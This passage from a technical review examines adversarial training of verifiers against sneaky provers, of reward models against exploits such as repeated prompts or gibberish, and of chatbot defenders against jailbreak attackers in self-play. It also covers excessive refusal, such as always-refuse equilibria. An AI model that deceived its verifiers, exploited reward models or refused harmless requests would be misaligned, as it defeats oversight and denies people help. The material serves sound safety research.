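| 1/100 | No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0 |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust |

For the verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute, one round of retraining produced all the hardening the test could measure. Later rounds may have hardened it further, but the test couldn't show this because the attackers were already running out of steps.

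The verifiers at 1/1,000 are more informative about the later rounds, but the researchers tuned the mixture of old and new data at this size. They chose the proportions partly by whether robustness rose from round to round, so the upward trend is partly a result of that choice. They reused these proportions for the other sizes, which makes the result at 1/100 more convincing.

They suspect that the smallest verifier could not check the solutions. The largest had more capacity than the verifiers that hardened, so its failure needs another explanation. They suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause in either case.

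A verifier can also become harder to fool by rejecting more solutions, correct and wrong alike. In the program-search experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, the frozen verifier overrated the attacker's programs by 0.037, while the verifier that was corrected each round underrated them by 0.101. The signed and gated tests partly guard against this because they compare the scores of wrong solutions with those of correct ones. In another test, Kirchner and colleagues gave each verifier equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the same round's helpful prover. The verifier's top choice was correct more often in later rounds.

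The attacks changed over the rounds. One early wrong solution with a high score answered a question about lemonade sales by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the families of women who sell it. A wrong solution from round 3 calculated how much paint two flatmates needed. It divided 1,150 square feet by 400 per gallon and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it overestimated the paint needed by one gallon. GPT-4's average rating of small portions of the sneaky solutions rose over the rounds, although the worst portion of each solution still scored very low.

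These changes are indirect evidence against cycling. Every prover starts from the same weights and could rediscover the rambling style of the first round if it still worked. Later provers made small arithmetic slips instead, which suggests that the verifier still resisted the cruder attacks, though a few printed examples can't establish this.

### When the verifier learns style instead of correctness

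Training with the correctness-gated reward did not harden the verifier steadily. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

Kirchner and colleagues think the cause was a stylistic shortcut. After the first round, most of the correct solutions in the verifier's data come from helpful provers and most of the wrong ones from sneaky provers. If the two roles write differently, the verifier can separate correct from wrong without checking any arithmetic. If all the sneaky solutions used bullet points, for example, a verifier that rejected bullet points would fit its data well, and the next sneaky prover could fool it just by writing in paragraphs.

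To look for such differences, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. Its score was the probability of ranking a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With the signed reward, the score came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With the gated reward, the two roles were easy to tell apart throughout training.

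This may be because a sneaky prover with the gated reward gains from being wrong even when it isn't convincing, as the table of rewards shows, so it has less reason to imitate the helpful prover's style early on. In the experiment, its accuracy did fall quickly while its verifier scores rose slowly. But the researchers did not repeat the training with the stylistic differences removed, so they haven't shown that the shortcut caused the lost ground. They note that the gated runs may instead have needed different settings or more rounds.

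Hardening against one reward also didn't always protect against another. In separate runs, the researchers trained every prover with the score-only reward until its accuracy dropped below 20%, then added correct and wrong solutions from throughout the run to the verifier's data. The prover generally took longer to reach that point in later rounds, although the verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute lost some of its gains. Verifiers with between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's compute benefited most. When the researchers attacked verifiers from these runs with the signed and gated rewards, robustness rose in some rounds but not in others, which testing with only the training reward would not have shown.

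### Longer runs on code and mathematics

*Neural Interactive Proofs* describes eight rounds of training on a harder task, checking whether a Python program meets its specification. The prover was GPT-4o and the verifier the smaller GPT-4o-mini. For each problem, the researchers took one working program and one with a subtle bug, typically an edit of about seven characters. In every round they fine-tuned both models from scratch on the records of all earlier rounds, following Kirchner and colleagues. The most accurate verifiers, which could question either one prover over several turns or two provers that couldn't talk to each other, were around 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone.

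However, this training made little use of successful deceptions. It used expert iteration, which trains a model on its own successful attempts, so the verifier trained only on cases it had judged correctly. Some verifiers that began by accepting too few programs then accepted even fewer. To correct this, the experimenters replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true answers during training. They also had the verifier judge each test program ten times and measured the share it got wrong every time, which fell for every form of interaction they tried.

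The main results describe the agents after all eight rounds. They show that training helped, but not whether each round improved on the last or whether the final verifier could still stop the first prover.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* also describes eight rounds and plots the first two. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, but this is only one comparison.

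Old attacks get much less weight in this verifier's training than in that of Kirchner and colleagues' verifier. The weight on round $i$ is proportional to $2^i$, so the newest round always supplies more than half of the translators' solutions. In the mixture for rounds 0 to 8, round 1 has a share of $2/511$, or about 0.4%. This weighting is closer to training against the latest opponent than to fictitious play, so a test of whether the round-1 attacks still fail at round 8 would be especially useful, but the results do not include one.

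The same work reran a version of Kirchner and colleagues' method with different models, giving the sneaky prover the right answer to speed up training. The experimenters stopped at round 4 because the sneaky prover could not match the helpful prover's score within eight passes through the data. This could mean the verifier had hardened or the sneaky prover had stalled. The helpful prover solved 22.3% of the test problems, compared with 56.9% for the decoupled method, so a verifier that is hard to fool does not guarantee a useful prover.

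One of the printed examples also raises doubts about what the decoupled verifier had learned. The problem asks how many library books people borrowed over two days, with 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. In round 8, the faithful and sneaky translators both write down 42 and 126 without adding them. The faithful solution then gives the right answer, 168, and the sneaky one gives 126. To tell them apart, the verifier has to do the missing addition itself, although the translation is meant to make solutions easy to check.

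### Reward models and shorter rounds

Reward models judge responses to open-ended questions, which, unlike mathematical problems, have no answer key. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to find responses that the target model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The attack worked on three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation.

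Each round added attacks to the existing data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Training stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked. But the attack relies on disagreement between two reward models and can miss any bad response that both overrate, so its failure doesn't show that no exploits remained.

The hardened reward models also did better in ordinary training. When Bukharin and colleagues trained language models to maximise the reward, performance kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. About 1,000 attack examples gave the best results, and adding more made the trained language model worse. The researchers think this is because the attacks were too similar.

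*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar benefits from adversarially trained reward models. Language models trained with them stayed closer to their starting point, and another language model acting as judge preferred their answers. This is evidence that the reward models were harder to exploit, but not that more rounds would keep helping.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* replaces full rounds with short turns in which each side takes five gradient steps while the other stays fixed. Half of the verifier's data are correct reasoning steps, and the rest come from current and past versions of the attacker, to prevent forgetting. The training uses the optimistic gradient method. Without it, the accuracy of a problem solver guided by the verifier fell from 85.2% to 79.2% in one set of tests.

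The attacks became subtler here too. On a problem about rolling a die, the attacker first miscounted the odd faces, then misread the rules, and later averaged two probabilities without weighting them. But the final verifier still accepted some solutions that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions, such as using the alternating series test on a series that doesn't alternate. The researchers suspect that their attacker struggled to generate this kind of error. If so, the weakness is part of the discovery gap, and more practice against the same saved attackers would not fix it.

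The paper includes a theorem that the optimistic method converges exponentially fast once penalties keep both sides close to their starting policies, with a footnote disclaiming that training actually finds the equilibrium. There is also a gap in the argument. It assumes that if each side's payoff is strongly concave in its own strategy, the joint updates must be stable. That doesn't follow in a game that isn't zero-sum. For instance, suppose the payoffs are

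$$xy - \frac{x^2}{4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad xy - \frac{y^2}{4},$$

where one side chooses $x$ and the other chooses $y$. Each payoff is concave in that side's own number. Yet starting from $x=y=1$, both sides gain by increasing their numbers, and small gradient steps push them up without limit. Stronger penalties would stop this, but the theorem would have to require them to be strong enough.

Some related methods differ in which attacks the defender learns from. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) takes its examples of reward hacking from the current attacker, so these examples do not protect the defender against forgetting earlier attacks. *SPC* (2025) labels attacks more strictly, accepting an altered reasoning step as wrong only if a model solves the problem at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered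 one. Without such a check, a verifier could learn to reject correct steps that merely look unusual.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) supports restarting the prover each round. It studied repeatedly retraining both a reward model and the language model that learns from it. Over the iterations, the language model tended to exploit the reward model's errors less, but the gains became smaller. Restarting the language model from its base version was reliable, though it limited how far training could go. Models started from other points often failed to recover from early exploitation.

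The table compares the five experiments that give enough detail about their training schedule. None of their main results include a cross-play table of earlier attackers against later verifiers.

| Experiment | Length | Attacks in the verifier's data | Main evidence of hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Five rounds in the main attack tests | All earlier rounds, equally weighted | Fresh attackers need more steps |
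| *Neural Interactive Proofs* | Eight rounds | All earlier rounds | Final verifiers judge new programs better |
| *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* | Eight rounds, two plotted | All earlier rounds, mostly the newest | The attacker needs more steps in round 2 |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Two rounds | All earlier rounds | The same attack method stops working |
| *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* | Turns of five gradient steps | Current and past attackers | The verifier guides problem solvers better |

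### What can five rounds show?

Five rounds are enough to detect a large improvement. If the number of steps to an exploit varied only by chance, five results would come out in increasing order once in 120 times. This evidence is weaker if a researcher tried several settings and kept one with a rising trend. With ten independent settings, the chance of finding at least one such trend by luck would be about 8%.

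But five rounds are too few to estimate the rate of convergence. If exploitability fell as $t^{-1/2}$, its value at round 5 would be 45% of its value at round 1. At the slower rate of $t^{-1/3}$, it would be 58%. Noise in the attackers' training could easily hide the difference. Exploitability can also rise temporarily. In the run of fictitious play on the three-patch game, it was 0.50 after two steps and 0.60 after five, although the averages eventually converge. So the setback with the correctness-gated reward doesn't rule out convergence, and five rounds of improvement don't rule out a continuing arms race.

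The limit on the attacker's training can also make an arms race look like convergence. Suppose each round of hardening doubles the number of steps an attacker needs, from 1,000 in round 1 to 16,000 in round 5. With a limit of 8,000 steps, attacks succeed through round 4 and fail in round 5. The developer might conclude that the verifier had become robust, but an attacker allowed 16,000 steps would still beat it. To tell an arms race from convergence, the developer would have to raise the limit as the verifier improves.

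Restarting every attacker from the same weights makes the step counts comparable but may overstate how much training a real attacker needs. Someone with access to the last successful sneaky prover could continue training it. In the Go experiment, the ninth attacker, which built on eight earlier ones, did far better against deep search than attackers trained without the intermediate rounds. A verifier should face both kinds of attacker, as well as some trained on a reward that the verifier's own training did not include.

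Checking for forgotten exploits would take much less work. The developer has already saved the wrong solutions from each round and only needs to run the later verifiers on them, preferably using problems that those verifiers did not see in training. *FORK* (2026), which hardens a guardrail for AI agents, keeps every checkpoint and scores the saved attackers against the saved guardrails.

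## Do language-model attackers and defenders settle when trained together?

The defender can also be a chatbot. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to get the chatbot to comply, which researchers call jailbreaking, and the chatbot has to refuse them while still answering harmless requests. Kirchner and colleagues restarted both of their models every round and kept the old attacks in the verifier's data. Five recent chatbot systems instead keep training the same models, and each side faces only the other's current or recent version.

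### Five versions of the game

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, which uses one network as both attacker and defender. The network rewrites a request as the attacker, then replies to the rewritten request as the defender, under different instructions. A separate classifier judges the exchange, and the network learns from both roles in the same update.

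*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGame, which trains two networks at the same time. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses two networks but trains them in turn, after teaching the attacker 20 ways to disguise a request. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) presents Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which uses a single frozen network and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, which switches between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps.

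| System, with date of first release | Weights | Updates | Payoffs | Opponent in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, June 2025 | Shared | Both roles at once | Zero-sum, plus rewards for format and for keeping the request's meaning | Current version |
| AdvGame, December 2025 | Separate | Both sides at once | Not zero-sum | Moving average of recent versions |
| MAGIC, February 2026 | Separate | In turn | Zero-sum, plus a format reward for the attacker | Current version |
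| ABS, May 2026 | Separate adapters on a shared frozen network | Order not stated | As in Self-RedTeam | Current version |
| AdvGRPO, June 2026 | Separate | In turn | Partly zero-sum | Current version |

AdvGame's moving average combines the weights of recent models, so it isn't a population of saved opponents. However, Liu and colleagues cite a system that does use population-based training to defend language models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

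### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues proved that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt. In their game, the defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a refusal, and between 0 and 1 for any other safe reply. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's.

For a proof by contradiction, suppose that some prompt produces an unsafe reply at equilibrium. An attacker could reduce the defender's score to −1 by always sending this prompt. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score must also be −1. But the defender could raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the equilibrium. Therefore, no prompt produces an unsafe reply at equilibrium.

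The same reasoning shows what an approximate equilibrium guarantees. Let $V(A,D)$ be the defender's expected score and $r(x)$ its expected score on prompt $x$. The attacker's best response is the prompt with the lowest $r(x)$, so the definition of exploitability gives

$$\min_x r(x) \;=\; \max_{D'} V(A,D') - \mathrm{Gap}(A,D) \;\ge\; -\mathrm{Gap}(A,D) ,$$

because the defender can always get at least 0 by refusing. If the exploitability is 0.05 and a prompt has no safe reply worth more than a refusal, the defender can reply to it unsafely at most 5% of the time. In the other direction, a single prompt that always draws an unsafe reply makes the exploitability at least 1, half of the largest possible value, however well the defender handles everything else.

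The theorem does not address whether training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It also defines safety by the classifier's judgement, so a harmful reply that the classifier misses counts as safe, and it covers only prompts the attacker can write. In training, the attacker also earns rewards for following a format and for keeping the original request's meaning, so the game is no longer exactly zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat these extra rewards as soft versions of rules that restrict the attacker. With strong enough rewards, the equilibrium approaches that of the restricted game, but the guarantee then covers only attackers that follow the rules.

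### Always refusing can be an equilibrium too

La Malfa and colleagues object that a defender can satisfy the theorem's guarantee and still be useless. A game with two prompts is enough to show this. The table gives the defender's score.

| | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0 | −1 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker always sends the harmful request and the defender always refuses. The attacker cannot gain by switching to the harmless request, because the defender would refuse that too and still score 0. The defender cannot gain by answering the harmful request either, so this is an equilibrium, even though the defender never helps anyone. A defender that refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one is also in equilibrium with the same attacker. Both defenders respond to this attacker's prompts in the same way and score 0.

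In the general version, always refusing is an equilibrium if the attacker sends only prompts for which no reply would earn a positive score. La Malfa and colleagues assume that the attacker starts with such prompts and keeps to similar ones with the same property.

This objection to the theorem is sound, but it applies less well to the training. Self-RedTeam's actual reward penalises refusing a harmless request, and a quarter of its training prompts are harmless requests that the attacker has not rewritten. A defender that refused everything could always do better by answering these requests. The Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered 96.0% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in one test set, slightly more than the original model's 94.8%. Excessive refusal did occur in other runs. A Llama model trained without hidden reasoning complied with only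 52.8% of harmless requests written to look like attacks, down from 98.4%.

Wen and colleagues use a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, in which the defender must give a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. In the two-prompt game, this rules out the defender that always refuses, because answering is the best reply to the harmless request.

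Subgame perfection also closes a gap in the original theorem for defenders that choose their replies at random. Suppose an ambiguous question has a helpful answer worth 1 and an unsafe one worth −1, and the attacker never asks it. A defender that gives the unsafe answer 40% of the time has an expected score of 0.2 on that question. The attacker gains nothing by switching to it from prompts worth 0, so this can still be a Nash equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender would never give the unsafe answer.

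The proof works prompt by prompt. If the defender gave a reply that scored less than the best one available, moving that reply's probability to the best reply would raise the defender's expected score. Every reply it gives must therefore have the maximum score for that prompt. A refusal or some other fallback scores at least 0, so the maximum is also at least 0, and every reply the defender gives is therefore safe.

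This proof does not involve the attacker. A defender that replies optimally to every prompt is safe whoever sends the prompts, much as a verifier that reads a solution before judging it has a best deterministic reply. Learning those replies is the difficult part. The defender learns only about the prompts it receives in training and any others to which that learning generalises, so training does not enforce the subgame-perfect condition on prompts that the attacker fails to find.

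### Is the game really zero-sum?

Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker's objective should not simply be the opposite of the defender's. A zero-sum attacker wins if it makes the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Causing gibberish is easier than getting the defender to comply with a harmful request, and resisting such attacks teaches the defender little about jailbreaks.

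Self-RedTeam's reward has a mild version of this problem. If the classifier labels a gibberish response as neither harmful nor a refusal, the defender receives the reward for harmlessness but also the penalty for not refusing a harmful request. The attacker therefore does better than it would against a refusal.

In AdvGame, the attacker is instead trained to make the defender mistake harmful requests for harmless ones, and vice versa. When the original request is harmful, the attacker's goal is to get a compliant reply, and when it is harmless, the goal is to get a deflection, which offers safe, related information instead of what the user asked for. A gibberish reply meets neither goal. The judge also compares two replies and picks the better one, because Paulus and colleagues found that scoring replies one at a time made it easier for the models to exploit the judge's mistakes.

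Robinson's theorem no longer applies once the game isn't zero-sum, but Paulus and colleagues give a different argument that a unique equilibrium exists. Both sides pay a penalty for moving away from their starting models, as in the regularised games of Perolat and colleagues. For each prompt $x$, the best defender then gives reply $y$ with probability

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta} ,$$

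where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With the attacker's prompts taken one at a time, this solution doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends each prompt. The attacker's best response to it is unique for the same reason, so the game has exactly one equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the defender keeps a small chance of giving any reply that the starting model might have given. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the experiments, a reply worth 1 less than another becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to it, but not impossible.

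The argument has a gap because the reward depends on the original request and whether it was harmful, and the defender is given neither. If the attacker can rewrite a harmful request and a harmless one into the same ambiguous text, the defender's best reply depends on how often the attacker produces that text from each, and therefore on the attacker's strategy. The proof also assumes that the defender can set its reply to each prompt independently, but a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt.

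The experiments do not isolate the effect of dropping the zero-sum payoffs. A version of AdvGame with a training algorithm similar to Self-RedTeam's had an attack success rate of 22.3% on the WildJailbreak benchmark, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. However, that version differed from Self-RedTeam in using separate weights as well as in its payoffs.

### When both roles share weights

Shared weights raise a different problem, because an update that helps one role can harm the other. Let $x$ be the attacker's prompt, $y$ the reply and $r$ the defender's score. The weight changes that most improve each role against its current opponent are

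$$g_D = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad g_A = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla \log \pi(x)\big] .$$

A shared network moves in the direction $g_D + g_A$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the defender's improvement against the old attacker is about

$$\eta\, g_D \cdot (g_D + g_A) \;=\; \eta\big(\lVert g_D \rVert^2 + g_D \cdot g_A\big) ,$$

and the attacker's improvement against the old defender is $\eta(\lVert g_A \rVert^2 + g_D \cdot g_A)$. With separate weights, neither has the term $g_D \cdot g_A$.

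If that term is negative, both sides learn more slowly. Suppose $g_D = (1, 0)$ and $g_A = (-0.6, 0.8)$. With separate weights, each side would improve by $\eta$. With shared weights, the network moves by $(0.4, 0.8)\eta$, and each side improves by only $0.4\eta$. If the two directions were exactly opposite and equally long, the shared network would not move, even though each side could still improve with separate weights.

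La Malfa and colleagues argue that this conflict removes the attacker's pressure on the defender and leaves a network that merely agrees with itself. They write the update as the sum of the gradients of the two sides' payoffs. Because those payoffs are exact opposites, their full gradients would always cancel, so the argument works only if each gradient covers just the text its own role wrote, as in the formulas above.

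Even then, the conflict is not inevitable, because the two roles have different instructions and a large network might learn them in nearly perpendicular directions, which would make $g_D \cdot g_A$ close to zero. La Malfa and colleagues do not report measuring this product. They also point out that after a successful defence, the shared network becomes less likely to repeat the failed attack, but a separate attacker would become less likely to repeat it too. Paulus and colleagues raise another objection to sharing weights, that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked will necessarily be unsafe as a defender.

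To test their explanation, La Malfa and colleagues compared ABS with Self-RedTeam on 100 harmful requests. Another language model judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Attacker | Defender | Success, 3B models | Success, 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS | 6% | 6% |

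The first two rows show that the ABS attackers were stronger, since the defender was the same in both rows. The last two rows are harder to interpret because both the attacker and the defender change. A stronger ABS attacker, a stronger ABS defender, or both could explain the difference.

Shared weights may not explain the difference in attacker strength, because the two methods also used different learning rates and ABS trained only 1–3% as many weights as Self-RedTeam. The smaller Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice about improving a prompt instead of writing the prompt itself, which could be a sign of conflict between the roles or an ordinary training failure.

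On the safety benchmarks, separate adapters helped the smallest model most. At 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam had the lower attack success rate on four of five tests. Larger networks may have more room to keep the roles apart, but the experiment did not test that explanation. One 7B run with separate adapters was working at step 50 but had collapsed by step 100. Collapsed models typically produced strings of exclamation marks, yet this one's measured attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 98%. The benchmark evidently counted many of its replies as successful attacks, which supports the concern about gibberish that Paulus and colleagues raised.

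### Did attack success level off?

Most of the reported training curves seem to settle.

| System | Attack success during training | Saved attackers against later defenders | Tests of the finished defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Fell, then levelled off | Not in the main results | Benchmarks and three automated searches |
| AdvGame | Stable in two versions, erratic in a third | Not in the main results | Benchmarks, three searches and its own final attacker |
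| MAGIC | Attacker improved early, then made less progress | Tested | Benchmarks and six searches |
| ABS | No curve reported, and one run collapsed | Not tested | Benchmarks and Self-RedTeam's attacker |
| AdvGRPO | Fluctuated, then levelled off after about 500 steps | Not in the main results | Benchmarks |

In Self-RedTeam, the defender did badly at first, then improved until the classifier judged nearly 100% of its replies harmless. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training moved towards the safe equilibrium. But the learning rate also fell to about a third of its starting value by the end of the run, which would flatten the curve even if training were not converging. The curves also average three runs. If those runs oscillated a third of a cycle apart, their average could be flat while each run kept oscillating, though the spread between runs would stay wide.

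Only MAGIC's main results include a cross-play table. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. They report that the attacker improved at first, the defender adapted quickly, and new attacks then became harder to find. They conclude that the game reached an equilibrium. They describe no return of old attacks, which is some evidence against cycling. But every attacker in the table came from the same training run, so we can't tell from the table whether the game reached an equilibrium or the attacker stopped learning.

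The attacker's training method makes this possible. MAGIC and AdvGRPO both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts score the same, the group provides no learning signal. If each attack has a 1% chance of success and a group contains eight attacks, about 92% of groups contain no successes. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, the attacker would then learn almost nothing about how to win, and its success rate would stay near 1% even if a much better attack existed.

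Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a related problem when both models started untrained. The defender dominated because stopping weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone before training the two together, and used graded scores with a separate reward for well-written prompts. That reward keeps the attacker learning when its attacks fail, but what it learns may not help it beat the defender.

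The attacker still narrowed to a few ways of disguising a request. Two methods that encourage more varied wording did not solve this, because the attacker could vary its words without changing its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this narrowing may explain why a set of older jailbreaks still succeeded against the defender 24–26% of the time. The levelling-off at 500 steps may therefore show that the defender had learned to stop one narrow group of attacks.

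Attackers in Self-RedTeam stayed more varied when the defender trained with them. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play. This suggests that the changing defender put pressure on the attacker even though the two shared weights. However, Wen and colleagues point out that varied attacks are not necessarily effective.

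AdvGame's curves were stable when the models learned from comparisons between replies. With GRPO, the curves were erratic and the defender's performance eventually declined. Bullwinkel and colleagues got stable training from GRPO with different rewards and a stronger starting attacker, so GRPO isn't inherently unstable.

They also tested how often the two sides should take turns. Switching after every step instead of every ten raised average attack success from 4.9% to 6.0% on HarmBench and from 21.8% to 22.9% on WildJailbreak. Both differences are smaller than the variation between the three random seeds, so the change had little measurable effect here, whereas the order of updates mattered in the xy game. These runs stopped at 300 steps, before the point where the longer run levelled off.

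### Attacks on the finished defenders

None of the five sets of main results includes a new attacker trained against the finished defender. The nearest substitute is an automated search, which tries many versions of a harmful request and adapts to the defender's replies. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each search succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B before and after training.

| Search | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
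|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, which rewrites a prompt repeatedly | 30.5 → 18.5 | 45.0 → 7.2 | 44.4 → 25.3 |
| TAP, which explores a tree of rewrites | – | 48.8 → 10.0 | 63.8 → 35.6 |
| GCG, which can produce unreadable text | – | 61.6 → 25.3 | 43.9 → 11.3 |
| AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts | 55.5 → 33.6 | – | 47.8 → 24.4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up its own strategies | – | – | 75.0 → 54.7 |
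| X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages | 88.0 → 80.0 | – | 94.9 → 85.4 |

Each system reduced the success of every search in its column. But if the defenders had reached the theorem's safe equilibrium, searches that write prompts the attacker could also have written would have failed every time. Self-RedTeam's defender looked almost perfectly harmless against its training partner, yet PAIR still succeeded on 18.5% of requests, using ordinary readable text in a single message. Some of these successes may come from disagreements between the classifiers that judged training and testing, but for most of them the more likely explanation is that the attacker never found these prompts during training.

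The successes of GCG and X-Teaming are weaker evidence on this point because they partly reflect attacks that the training games left out. AdvGame deliberately defends only against readable attacks, and Self-RedTeam trained on single messages.

Paulus and colleagues also tested AdvGame's final attacker with ten attempts at each request. It succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original model and 11.3% against the trained defender. The defender had trained against this same attacker, so a new attacker could probably succeed more often.

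The fixed benchmarks are a poor way to compare the systems. All five research groups tested Qwen2.5-7B on the harmful attacks in WildJailbreak, and the table shows the percentage that succeeded.

| Tested by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | The group's other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4 | 48.9 | – |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6 | 41.1 | AdvGame, 8.5 |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1 | 44.2 | MAGIC, 19.8 |
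| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7 | 72.6 | ABS, 75.6 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 85.9 | – | AdvGRPO, 31.7 |

Self-RedTeam's result varies from 41.1% to 72.6%, and even the original model's result varies by 20 percentage points. The groups used different judges and settings, so AdvGame's 8.5% and AdvGRPO's 31.7% are not directly comparable. Within the same set of AdvGRPO experiments, replacing the 7B attacker with a 14B one made the defender safer, cutting the attack success rate to 21.2%. However, the defender then complied with only 88.8% of harmless requests, down from 95.6%.

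Experiments with a fixed attacker show more directly what training both sides contributes. In AdvGame, fixing the attacker's ability to jailbreak raised attack success from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. MAGIC found the opposite on WildJailbreak, where its defender let through 19.8% of attacks after training against a changing attacker and 12.7% after training against a frozen one. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker also answered fewer harmless requests that sounded suspicious, 81.2% compared with 94.5%. A changing attacker can therefore improve the balance between safety and helpfulness without making the defender safer on every test.

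Bullwinkel's group could run a stronger test by training an attacker against the finished co-trained defender while keeping the defender fixed. When they used this method against GPT-4.1, the attacker's single-message success rate on HarmBench rose from 33% to 79.5%, so the method can find weaknesses in a capable fixed model. If the attacker failed against the co-trained defender, that would be better evidence of robustness than a flat training curve.

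Saving old attackers to check whether their attacks return would take little storage. An ABS adapter for the 7B model adds as few as 80 million weights, so about 90 saved attackers would take up as much space as one more copy of the full model. Those attackers could also serve as opponents in later training.
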